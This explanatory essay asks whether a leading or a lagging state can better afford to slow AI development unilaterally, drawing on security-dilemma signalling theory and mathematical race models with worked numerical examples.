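# Whether the Leading or the Lagging State Can Better Afford Unilateral AI Restraint

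## What it means for a state to hold back in AI

A state practises unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) when it slows or stops some of its own AI development without a prior agreement that its rival will do the same. If the leader, the state with the best AI systems, holds back, its rival draws closer each month, but the leader stays ahead until its margin runs out. If the laggard, the state trying to catch up, holds back, it makes less progress in catching up. Its rival also may not believe that it chose to slow down, since a shortage of chips or money would look much the same from outside. The United States is ahead of China at the frontier, by several months according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. In Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), Chen Jing of a Beijing research institute acknowledged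 US advantages in chips, foundation models and capital.

The usual motive for holding back is safety. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe an industry in which models increasingly help build their successors, safety measures keep failing, and most developers would rather catch up on safety before accelerating further. But Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but also spends more months exposed to that level's dangers. Delay therefore reduces risk only if the added knowledge lowers it more than the longer exposure raises it.

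### Pausing, pacing and having no choice

A pause temporarily stops a specified kind of AI development, while pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Gan sorts an AI company's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) into three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Pacing shrinks the share spent on capability research. A pause cuts that share to zero, though the other two uses can continue. Gan counts a pause as one form of pacing, but separating the terms is more useful when asking what a state gives up. Neither stops chips from accumulating, so a state that resumes work after a pause has more hardware than when it stopped.

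ChinaTalk does not count delaying the public release of a finished model as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Leicht notes that the industry has no agreed standard for "paced" development, which might refer to capability thresholds, to the allocation of computing power, or to how a company splits its resources between selling current models and building new ones. A rival could not tell whether a promise of pacing had been kept without knowing which of these it covered.

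Lead time is the number of months the laggard needs, at its present speed, to reach what the leader has now. Gan argues that a leader that halts can stay ahead for longer than that, because a laggard advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has already worked out, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. In Gan's example, a laggard six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted completely. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts. Gan offers them as an illustration, not as an estimate for any country, and the reasoning does not depend on them. A leader that only slows down may never lose first place, but a narrower gap shortens any later halt it could make without being caught.

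Restraint also has to be a choice. A state that slows because it lacks chips, money or skill is under forced restraint. Chinese industry provided an example late in 2026, after Washington tightened its rules on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Reuters, cited in Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, the developer Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expected to release large models a year or more apart, instead of every six months, if it lost all foreign computing power. If Beijing had announced a pause in those weeks, American analysts would have struggled to tell whether it was a choice or a result of the shortage.

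### The security dilemma, and Osgood's way out

Rivals find it hard to hold back even when both would prefer a slower race. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any such fleet could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy too, Britain saw it as a threat. Because no higher authority can enforce agreements between states, a policy that would benefit all of them if all followed it can ruin a state that follows it alone. AI fits this pattern well because a system that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks can also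 find them in a rival's.

One response is reassurance, action meant to convince a rival that a state does not intend to exploit or attack it. Statements alone do little to reassure, since a hostile government can make the same ones. A costly signal is more informative because it is an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take than a state without them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a state that mobilises troops in a crisis, where others can infer from the expense that it is serious. To reassure a rival by the same logic, a state gives up something that an aggressor would want to keep. Two difficulties get worse when the prize is very large. An aggressor might accept a heavy loss now to collect the prize later, and a government with peaceful aims today may have different aims, or different leaders, by the time it holds overwhelming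 power.

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a credible commitment by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, even after it has acquired the means. This is different from slowing down, since a government could make that commitment while developing AI as fast as it can, or slow its laboratories without promising anything about how it would use what they eventually built.

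The best-known plan for reassurance by deeds came from Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. In October 1961 he told an audience at Harvard that every move in the Cold War produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image" on the other side. He hoped that if each side copied the other's threats so readily, it might copy peaceful steps too. His working definition of a unilateral initiative was an activity peaceful in itself that also "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side" (The Harvard Crimson, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, 1961). One example he discussed was withdrawal from some foreign bases.

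Osgood turned this into a procedure in a 1962 book and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. His rules, which the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted, are roughly as follows. A state publicly announces a step before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy to reduce tension, and openly invites the rival to respond in some form. It then carries out the step and keeps taking others for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond immediately. It matches the risk of later steps to how far the rival has reciprocated. The steps should include cultural, economic and legal gestures as well as military ones.

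The state never gives up its defence. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that Osgood wanted each concession to be small and reversible enough to keep America secure, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something had changed. If the adversary made a comparable concession, the United States would take a bigger step. Otherwise, it could reverse its own concessions without major loss.

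These requirements conflict. A concession that a state can cancel without loss is weak evidence of its intentions, but a much more convincing one may be dangerous to make. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) favors the more convincing kind, advising states that want a response to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. A pause in AI falls between the two. A government can end it in a day, which makes it safe but unconvincing, yet the government cannot recover the months it has already given up.

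Bidgood and Revill advise states to take unilateral steps when both sides are at a similar stage of military modernisation. If that carries over to AI, a wide gap makes the rival less likely to reciprocate, whichever side moves first. They base this advice on three American and Soviet cases, and they acknowledge that so few cases limit how far it generalises. They also warn that no rival is bound to reciprocate, that governments have dismissed such offers as propaganda, and that unilateral steps usually lack an agreed means of verification.

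### Three meanings of "afford"

A state that holds back in AI risks at least three kinds of loss, and people who disagree about whether it can withstand the consequences are often talking about different ones.

The material loss from slowing down is that the state gets new capabilities later, along with the income and military uses they bring, even if its rival behaves well. Lower spending on development offsets part of this loss. A leader mostly suffers a delay, while a laggard loses the chance to catch up. If chip shortages would have slowed the laggard anyway, though, it may lose very little by announcing a slowdown.

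The loss from exploitation is what the state suffers if the rival uses the pause to get ahead, or further ahead. Jervis thought fear of this loss drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can, in his phrase, "afford to be cheated" find it easier to trust because they have a margin of time and error. They can wait to see what the other side does and then respond, rather than arm merely because it might. After the Napoleonic Wars, he writes, Britain was protected by the sea and could let an aggressor reveal himself before acting. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it reacted to every disturbance.

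By this reasoning, the leader in AI looks like Britain, but only while its government believes it has the margin. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was so safely ahead that even a Soviet lead in the new weapon would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The two camps disagreed about what a temporary Soviet lead would allow Moscow to do, and measuring the lead in months could not have settled that. The same question applies to AI, where being overtaken for a while is a disaster only if the rival can do something decisive in the meantime. In Gan's model, a laggard that secretly works through a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first once it restarts.

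A state loses reputation when others see its restraint as weakness. Jervis observed that when a large power retreats in a way that would look normal for a small one, it looks like weakness that invites predators. His point concerns a state's size rather than its position in the AI race, so it applies to both Washington and Beijing, though rivals would read restraint differently in each case. They might decide that a leader who slows down has lost its nerve or is in trouble at home. They might take a laggard's pause as an admission that it could not keep up.

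Restraint can be safe for a state in one respect and still risky in another. A state with a long lead can pause for some months with little risk that a rival will exploit it, but the pause could do considerable harm to its reputation. A lagging state that is short of chips may lose little materially by giving up its plans, but doing so can still be dangerous because its rival is already ahead and could use the pause to build a lead too long to close.

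Jervis warns that a state kept safe by its much greater strength can also exploit others, so they arm in response. The lead that lets a state risk restraint therefore gives the laggard a reason to keep working on AI. Jervis prefers a position in which a state would suffer little if others cheated but would lose heavily in the long run if cooperation collapsed, because this gives others some leverage over its behaviour.

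### Restraint by companies and restraint by states

Most moves toward restraint in 2026 came from companies. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace its development, and the heads of other American companies voiced support. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development. None of this amounts to restraint by the United States. For that, Leicht writes, the companies would still have to agree on a standard and a way to check compliance, and then the government would have to remove legal barriers to their coordination and write the standard into law so that no company could defect. He argues that if one major developer stays out, almost as much risk remains.

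The two kinds of restraint also expose different parties to different risks. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to a competitor in the same city, while its country's position hardly changes. A government that slows all its companies at once protects them from each other but, as Gan notes, still has to fear a foreign programme that has not slowed.

Neither government took up the call. President Trump indicated that he was not interested. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. Singer suspects that this dismissal reflected the politics of the moment more than a permanent position, and that China's stance could change if Chinese companies begin to see catastrophic risks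 in their own models.

A rival may not distinguish between a company and its state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts who discussed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Such analysts could interpret a company's slowdown as national policy, but they would also weigh it against the government's actions. In November 2026, the US government introduced new limits on Chinese access to American chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* counts the rule among American efforts to stop China from catching up.

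## What a rival can infer from restraint by the stronger or the weaker side

When a state slows its AI development, its rival has to judge why. If the rival concludes that the state is only waiting for a better moment, or has run short of chips, it has little reason to slow down in turn. The central result of Kydd (2000), *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Relative strength matters because it affects how risky a state's restraint is and how many other explanations there are for it.

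### Kydd's model of reassurance

Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain how the model works in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, and they also tested it in a laboratory. The model has two types of state. A trustworthy state would rather return its rival's cooperation than take advantage of it, while a hostile state would rather take advantage. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the probability that its rival is trustworthy, which Kydd calls "trust". Both types lose equally when a rival cheats them, but only the hostile type gains by cheating. A hostile state that cooperates therefore gives up an opportunity that a trustworthy state doesn't want, and this difference lets a rival infer something about a state's type from its cooperation.

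Yoder and Haynes illustrate the game with payoffs in which a trustworthy state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it cheats a cooperating rival, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if it cooperates and the rival cheats. Suppose the state expects trustworthy rivals to cooperate and hostile ones to cheat, and let t be the probability it assigns to its rival being trustworthy. Cooperating then yields 2t − (1 − t) on average and cheating yields t, so the state should cooperate only if t is above one half.

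The game has two rounds, and both states move simultaneously in each. The first round is worth α times as much as the second. A hostile state can cheat immediately and reveal itself, or it can cooperate in the first round to win its rival's trust and then cheat in the second. When α is small, a hostile state gives up little by cooperating first, so hostile states cooperate too and their rivals learn little. When α is very large, even trustworthy states won't risk cooperating. For a range of values in between, only trustworthy states cooperate.

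Kydd later claimed, in a 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, that trustworthy states can find such a range however little they trust each other at the start. The payoffs above support him, but they also show that the range can become narrow. For a hostile state, the 2 and the 1 are swapped. If it cheats immediately, it can expect 2αt now and nothing later. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it can expect αt − α(1 − t) now and 2t later, so it does better to cheat immediately when α is above 2t. By the same comparison, a trustworthy state will cooperate as long as α is below 2t/(1 − 2t). With trust at 0.3, the first step must therefore be worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times what follows. With trust at 0.1, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25 times, and a government that doesn't know how its rival values the step would need luck to choose one within it.

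Another of Kydd's models, in *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), supports the common intuition that small cooperative gestures build trust, which was the basis of Osgood's plan. In the two-round game, however, a gesture can be too small to be informative.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money. They told players that their partner had a one in three, one in two or two in three chance of being trustworthy, and varied α from 0.2 to 2. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth least, not much above their share of all players, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Two trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were moderate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

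But the players cooperated far less often than the theory predicts. When initial trust was one in three, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are weak evidence about how governments behave, but the shortfall is harder to dismiss because Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. The result gives some support to pessimists such as Rosato, who argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that the dilemma almost invariably makes great powers compete. Neither player had a lead, so the experiment cannot show whether people read restraint differently when the stronger side shows it than when the weaker side does.

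### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a government thinks there is a 0.3 chance that its rival is trustworthy. It expects a trustworthy rival to restrain its AI development with probability 0.6 and a hostile one with probability 0.1. The chance that the rival is trustworthy and shows restraint is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the chance that it is hostile and shows restraint is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If the government sees restraint, its belief that the rival is trustworthy should rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72, well above the 0.5 at which a trustworthy state should start to cooperate.

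Now suppose the rival is the laggard, and there is a 0.5 chance that it lacked the chips or money to continue. A trustworthy laggard will slow down with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and a hostile one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. After seeing the slowdown, the government should raise its belief that the rival is trustworthy only to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.385), or about 0.38.

A leader plainly could have continued, so nobody will suspect that a shortage forced it to stop. But if its lead is wide enough to make restraint safe, a hostile leader could also hold back, perhaps to look peaceful or to lull its rival. If a hostile leader would do so with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, the rival's belief that the leader is not hostile rises from 0.3 to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39.

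| Who slows down | Chance that a trustworthy state slows | Chance that a hostile state slows | Belief after slowing | Belief after carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state with no shortage and no comfortable margin | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| A laggard that may be short of chips | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| A leader with a comfortable margin | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The leader's margin makes restraint safe, so a rival can infer less from it. The laggard's weakness means that if it holds back it may never catch up, but also makes its restraint ambiguous to a rival. The two results are almost equal only because of the numbers chosen, but the direction of both effects does not depend on those numbers.

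The last column shows a further disadvantage for the laggard. Only a state that has the chips can continue, so a rival will judge a laggard that continues as harshly as a state with no shortage, yet give it little credit for slowing down.

The two sides would have to strengthen their signals in different ways. A laggard needs to show that it had a choice. If it could lower the suspected chance of a shortage from 0.5 to 0.1, for instance by letting foreigners see working chips sitting idle, the rival's belief that it is trustworthy would rise to 0.59. Holding back for longer would help less, since the same shortage could explain every additional month. A leader needs to give up more. Suppose it takes a larger step, which a trustworthy leader would take with probability 0.3 and a hostile one with probability 0.05. Belief again rises to 0.72, but trustworthy leaders take this step only half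 as often as the smaller one. A long pause can have a similar effect, because each month uses up some of the lead that made the first month easy to give up.

Whether the rival reciprocates restraint depends not only on what it infers but also on how much it would lose if the other side cheated. The threshold of one half assumed a loss of 1. For a loss of L, the same calculation gives a threshold of L/(1 + L). A leader watching a laggard may have enough margin that it would lose only 0.5 if the laggard cheated. Its threshold would then be one third, and even the muddied signal of 0.38 would be enough. For a laggard that could lose 4 if the leader cheated, the threshold is 0.8, and even the clear signal of 0.72 falls short. On these assumptions, the laggard can more easily persuade its rival to reciprocate, provided that the leader's government believes its margin is real.

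### Concessions from strength and from weakness

Winston Churchill made the best-known statement about relative power and concessions in December 1950, after Chinese forces had driven back the United Nations army in Korea. The House of Commons was debating Prime Minister Clement Attlee's talks in Washington, and Churchill, then leader of the opposition, said that Attlee's declaration against appeasement needed a more precise definition. He called appeasement "from weakness and fear" "alike futile and fatal", but said appeasement from strength was "magnanimous and noble" and perhaps the only path to world peace (Hansard, 1950). He added that nations tend to do the reverse, bullying when strong and becoming better mannered when weak.

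Applied to the worked example, Churchill's distinction addresses the laggard's problem but not the leader's. A strong state's concession is more informative because it is unlikely to look forced, but Churchill didn't consider that a strong state may also concede because it gives up so little. The Roman maxim he quoted in support recommends sparing the conquered, which is very different from slowing down while a rival is still racing.

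Later in the speech, Churchill declined to apply his own rule to the weapon in which the West was strongest. Apart from the atomic bomb, he said, the West was very weak and would probably remain so for several years. He therefore opposed any promise not to use the bomb first, since it was almost the West's only defence, and warned against "gratuitously self-imposed restrictions". He was talking about using the bomb rather than developing it, but his reasoning suggests he didn't think a lead in one technology made a state strong enough to concede. A government that relies on its AI lead to make up for weaknesses elsewhere could accept Churchill's distinction and still refuse to slow down.

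According to Jervis, how an observer interprets a concession depends on what they think drives the conflict. In what he called the spiral model, the cause is mutual fear, and a concession calms the other side. In his deterrence model, the cause is one side's ambition, and a concession invites more demands because it suggests weak resolve. Strength only partly protects a state from seeming irresolute because, as his remark about great powers implies, a retreat can look worse when the state had no obvious need to make it.

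A single act of restraint can change a rival's estimate of both a state's aims and its willingness to fight. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's, from bargaining, in which it tries to show that it will fight for what is in dispute. He notes that the United States bargains with China over Taiwan while unsure what China wants from the world economic order. An American pause in AI could thus persuade Beijing both that Washington has no plan to dominate it and that Washington would be less firm over Taiwan.

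Charles Glaser, another scholar of the security dilemma, is more hopeful about restraint. Recalling an earlier essay in Foreign Affairs' *Fear Factor* (2024), he argues that cooperation and unilateral restraint can be a state's best options in an insecure world. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which essentially banned missile defences that would have threatened the other side's ability to retaliate. The treaty bound both superpowers, so it is better evidence for agreements than for unilateral restraint. According to Yoder, both Glaser and Kydd acknowledge that a state that only wants security ends up less protected if it reassures its rival by buying defensive weapons that work less well than offensive ones.

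Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state seeking only security must often make itself more vulnerable to prove it. He argues that reassurance is no easier when defence has the advantage and is distinguishable from offence, although scholars had expected it to be easiest then. Under those conditions even hostile states prefer defensive weapons, so only a large concession can distinguish a security-seeking state from a hostile one. In his account, a state can reassure others without endangering itself only if offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

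A leader with a comfortable margin resembles Montgomery's state with a defensive advantage. A rival can infer little from its small concessions because the leader is safe, and a concession large enough to be convincing would remove that safety. AI also seems to fail his test of whether offensive and defensive capabilities can be distinguished, at least in cyber security, where one system can serve both purposes. A government can't easily show good faith by giup only the offensive capability. It would have to slow work on both and lose some defence as a result.

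A leader's offer to slow both sides equally is even weaker evidence of good intentions, since it would preserve the leader's advantage. Yoder observes that an arms control agreement reassures the other side only if it favours that side, because a hostile state would also sign one that improved its own relative position. An equal slowdown might reduce the dangers of the technology, but a hostile leader would also have good reason to propose it.

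A promise of restraint adds little to what a rival can infer from the restraint itself. Governments can often make threats believable by issuing them in public, since voters may punish a leader who backs down. But experiments that Yoder cites found that voters punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. A president who promised a pause and then resumed development because of China might lose no support, so Beijing would have to judge the promise by how many months of development the United States had already given up.

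A pause may also fail to reassure a rival because its motive is unclear. Yoder argues that reassurance is weaker when the receiver can't tell which issue lies behind an act. Governments and companies mostly discuss slowing AI because they fear accidents and loss of control, and a hostile government would have the same fears about its own systems. A rival may therefore learn almost nothing about how a state intends to use AI from restraint motivated by safety, even if that restraint is sincere. In the worked example, such fears would raise the hostile state's chance of slowing, whether it was the stronger or the weaker side.

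### Whether a rising laggard can reassure at all

A laggard that is catching up may cooperate now because it is weak and behave differently once it is strong. Yoder calls this biding time, and regards it as a serious barrier to reassurance while power is shifting. A hostile rising state that challenged its rival early would provoke opposition and endanger its own growth. It can avoid this by cooperating, then make its demands later, when it can get better terms. Trustworthy rising states also cooperate, so a rival can't use cooperation to tell them from hostile ones.

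Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers knew that even a hostile China would have gone along with American-led institutions to keep growing. China could hardly have convinced them that its cooperation would last, and Washington hedged against China. Yoder leaves open that rising states can sometimes reassure others, but he argues that earlier models, including Kydd's two-round game, made reassurance look too easy by leaving out shifts in power.

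The leader in his account has less to prove because others have less to fear from it as its relative power declines. They have also already seen how it behaved when it was least constrained, which helps the leader only if it behaved well.

In AI, however, the leading state is not necessarily in decline. If its lead is growing, it can expect to be freer later. A leader that expects recursive self-improvement, with AI doing more and more of the work of building its successors, might hold back for some months while it is still vulnerable and feel no need to do so afterwards. Its rival would then have the reasons for distrust that Yoder gives. Which state has the harder task depends on which way each expects the gap to move, and the two governments may disagree about that.

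In Yoder's account, hostile rising states cooperate so that they can keep growing. A lagging state that slows its own AI development gives up some of that growth. Real restraint in AI should therefore be better evidence of peaceful intentions than good behaviour in trade or diplomacy, because a patient aggressor would want to keep developing AI while cooperating on everything else.

The argument holds only if the laggard is giving up growth that it could have had. It fails if a shortage of chips would have prevented that growth anyway, or if the laggard continues the work in secret. A laggard could also pause its own frontier work but keep benefiting from the leader's progress at little cost, by training on the outputs of stronger models and using published ideas. If its announcement persuaded the leader to slow down as well, a hostile laggard might gain on balance. To reassure its rival,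 a rising laggard therefore needs a pause that also covers these cheaper ways of catching up and that outsiders can verify.

The leader can also use restraint to learn about the laggard. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, models a declining state that withdraws from a region, removing a constraint on the rising state's behaviour there. A hostile rising state is then more tempted to act, so if the rising state stays cooperative, the declining state learns more than it could have before withdrawing. Yoder's dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, illustrates such strategies with cases including Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere before its rapprochement with the United States.

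In AI, the leader would test the laggard's intentions by slowing down and watching whether the laggard sped up. The laggard's chip shortage spoils this test too, because a state without spare chips can't speed up whatever its intentions. A patient laggard might also hold back if it could not yet overtake the leader. And a power that withdraws from a single region can limit what it puts at risk, which is harder for a state giving up part of its lead in a technology with so many uses.

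Pressure is another way to test a rising state. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, argues that limited containment, short of war, reduces a rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals of cooperation. More recently, Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, model limited conflict as a way for a rising state to make its assurances credible.

American limits on China's access to chips look like containment of this kind, and by Yoder's argument they could make Chinese cooperation in general more believable. But they make a Chinese slowdown in AI less believable as restraint, because each tightening raises the chance that China had no choice. A slowdown would give Washington better evidence of restraint if it began while Chinese companies could still get the chips to continue.

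## What mathematical models of races say about the leader and the laggard

Even a state that trusts its rival has to work out whether slowing down is in its own interest. Race models are one way to do that. They leave out most of the politics and calculate how fast each competitor would go, given what both stand to gain and lose.

In a race model, each competitor has a position, which represents how capable its technology is, and chooses a speed. Going faster takes more money in the older models and usually reduces safety in the newer ones. The first to finish wins a prize, and the loser gets less, or nothing if the winner takes all. Models of AI races add a risk of disaster that grows with speed. This risk is often expressed as a hazard, which is the chance per month of a disaster if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month means about an 11% chance of disaster over a year. The modeller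 then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs.

### Laggards that give up

The older models describe firms racing for a patent. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), by the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers, models two firms that work through a series of research steps and can see each other's progress. In their model, the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and both try hardest when they are close together.

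An example with invented numbers shows why a laggard may give up. A patent is worth 10, each remaining step costs 2, and a firm must commit the money in advance. A firm two steps from the end must spend 4, so it should continue if its chance of winning is above 40%. A firm four steps away must spend 8 and needs a chance above 80%, which it is unlikely to have while a rival is ahead. It therefore stops, and the leader can finish without hurrying.

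The laggard in these models gives up because it expects the leader to keep going. If the leader visibly slows down, the laggard's chances improve and it may rejoin the race, so a leading state can't assume that a rival that has given up won't exploit a pause. The result also depends on the loser getting little or nothing. A lagging country has stronger reasons to continue than a firm that is losing a patent race, because second place in AI is still worth something and the country gets part of its progress from the leader with little effort. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that research in the patent models creates no danger that both sides share.

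A laggard may also hold back because the technology is dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader considering restraint therefore faces the most danger from a laggard that is both capable and very hostile.

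Stafford and Trager (2022) found in *The IAEA Solution* that a laggard will sometimes agree to give up one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. When preeminence is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. A laggard that holds back without a pact may miss the chance to get the leader's discoveries in exchange.

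### How much caution a lead can buy

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

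Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams know it. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives the laggard an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the laggard accepts defeat, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e. Once its lead is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

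With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 without losing. If enmity rises to 1, so that the winner takes all, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The danger comes from the winner's choices, but how careful the leader can be depends on how much risk the laggard would take. If the laggard could convince the leader that it would never race recklessly, the leader could be more careful without losing.

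At an enmity of 1, a team is as badly off after a rival's safe victory as after a disaster, so the laggard has nothing to lose by gambling. The 80% figure depends heavily on that assumption. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and let a disaster be much worse than defeat. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

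In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. They assume a 15% chance of disaster if a racing state wins, based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. Pausing makes a state less likely to win but doesn't take it out of the race, so it is closer to pacing than to a full stop. The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced.

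| | The leader pauses alone | The laggard pauses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its own chance of winning | Falls from 88% to 62% | Falls from 12% to 3% |
| Chance of disaster (15% if both race) | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| How costly a disaster must be for the pause to pay, if a safe victory is worth 1 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning by 26 percentage points and the laggard's by only 9, yet a disaster has to be far worse before pausing is worthwhile for the laggard. This is because a leader that pauses will probably still win, in which case its pause removes the danger, while a laggard that pauses wins only 3% of the time and reduces the danger only in those cases.

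With these numbers, the leader pauses and the laggard races anyway if a disaster is between about 1.4 and about 3.6 times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues call this range "Subversion". Above it, the laggard prefers to join the pause. Between equals, neither state would pause alone unless a disaster were nearly nine times as bad as victory is good. These results come from a game in which each state chooses once and can't respond to the other's choice, so a leader can't resume racing when it sees the laggard closing in.

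### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Investment theory implies that a firm that could ruin itself by moving too early should wait, if the loss would fall only on the firm. In a race, a state also has a motive for *preemption*, moving early to stop a rival from doing so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large disaster doesn't affect the state's decision if it would fall on everyone. If the same disaster would strike whether the state or its rival deploys first, the state suffers the same loss either way. Only the difference between winning and losing remains, and that favours going first.

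The argument holds only if the rival would go ahead anyway and be just as dangerous. It fails for the leader in the table, whose pause cuts the chance of disaster by more than half, but it is nearly right for the laggard, whose pause lowers the chance by less than half a percentage point. A lagging government could therefore sincerely believe that AI may be catastrophic and still see little point in stopping alone.

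### When two developers can sustain pacing

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that each choose a speed between zero and one and can change it at any time, including in response to each other. A safety threshold, representing safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

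The main result compares the "effective hazard" with two cutoffs. The effective hazard is the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risk. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level cannot sustain pacing, because either would do better by racing whatever the other did. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium, and a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

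In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm starts slightly ahead, exactly on the safety threshold. If the leader paces until the other firm catches up and both then pace, neither ever faces a disaster. If the other firm never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down temporarily, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, partly because the leader can start racing again. It could be much greater if the initial lead were larger or first place were more valuable.

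In this pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it draws level, while the leader paces or pauses, and the firms hold back together only once they are tied. All the danger comes from the more capable firm, so restraint by the laggard makes nobody safer. If the laggard slowed down, the leader would also have to wait longer for it and would be less willing to wait. By pacing, the leader gives up its entire lead. Sometimes it races a little further before pausing, and if safety is too far behind, it prefers to race forever.

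Pacing becomes easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, when the risk is higher, or when firms care more about the future. But even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, mutual racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough.

The risk of stopping depends heavily on whether a state can resume. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can never restart once they stop. A firm that stops first is hurt by every delay before its rival also stops, and in one possible equilibrium both firms race forever because neither expects the other to stop. A state that dismantles its programme, or loses the people who ran it, takes a much larger risk than one that can restart within weeks.

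### Capabilities that a rival cannot see

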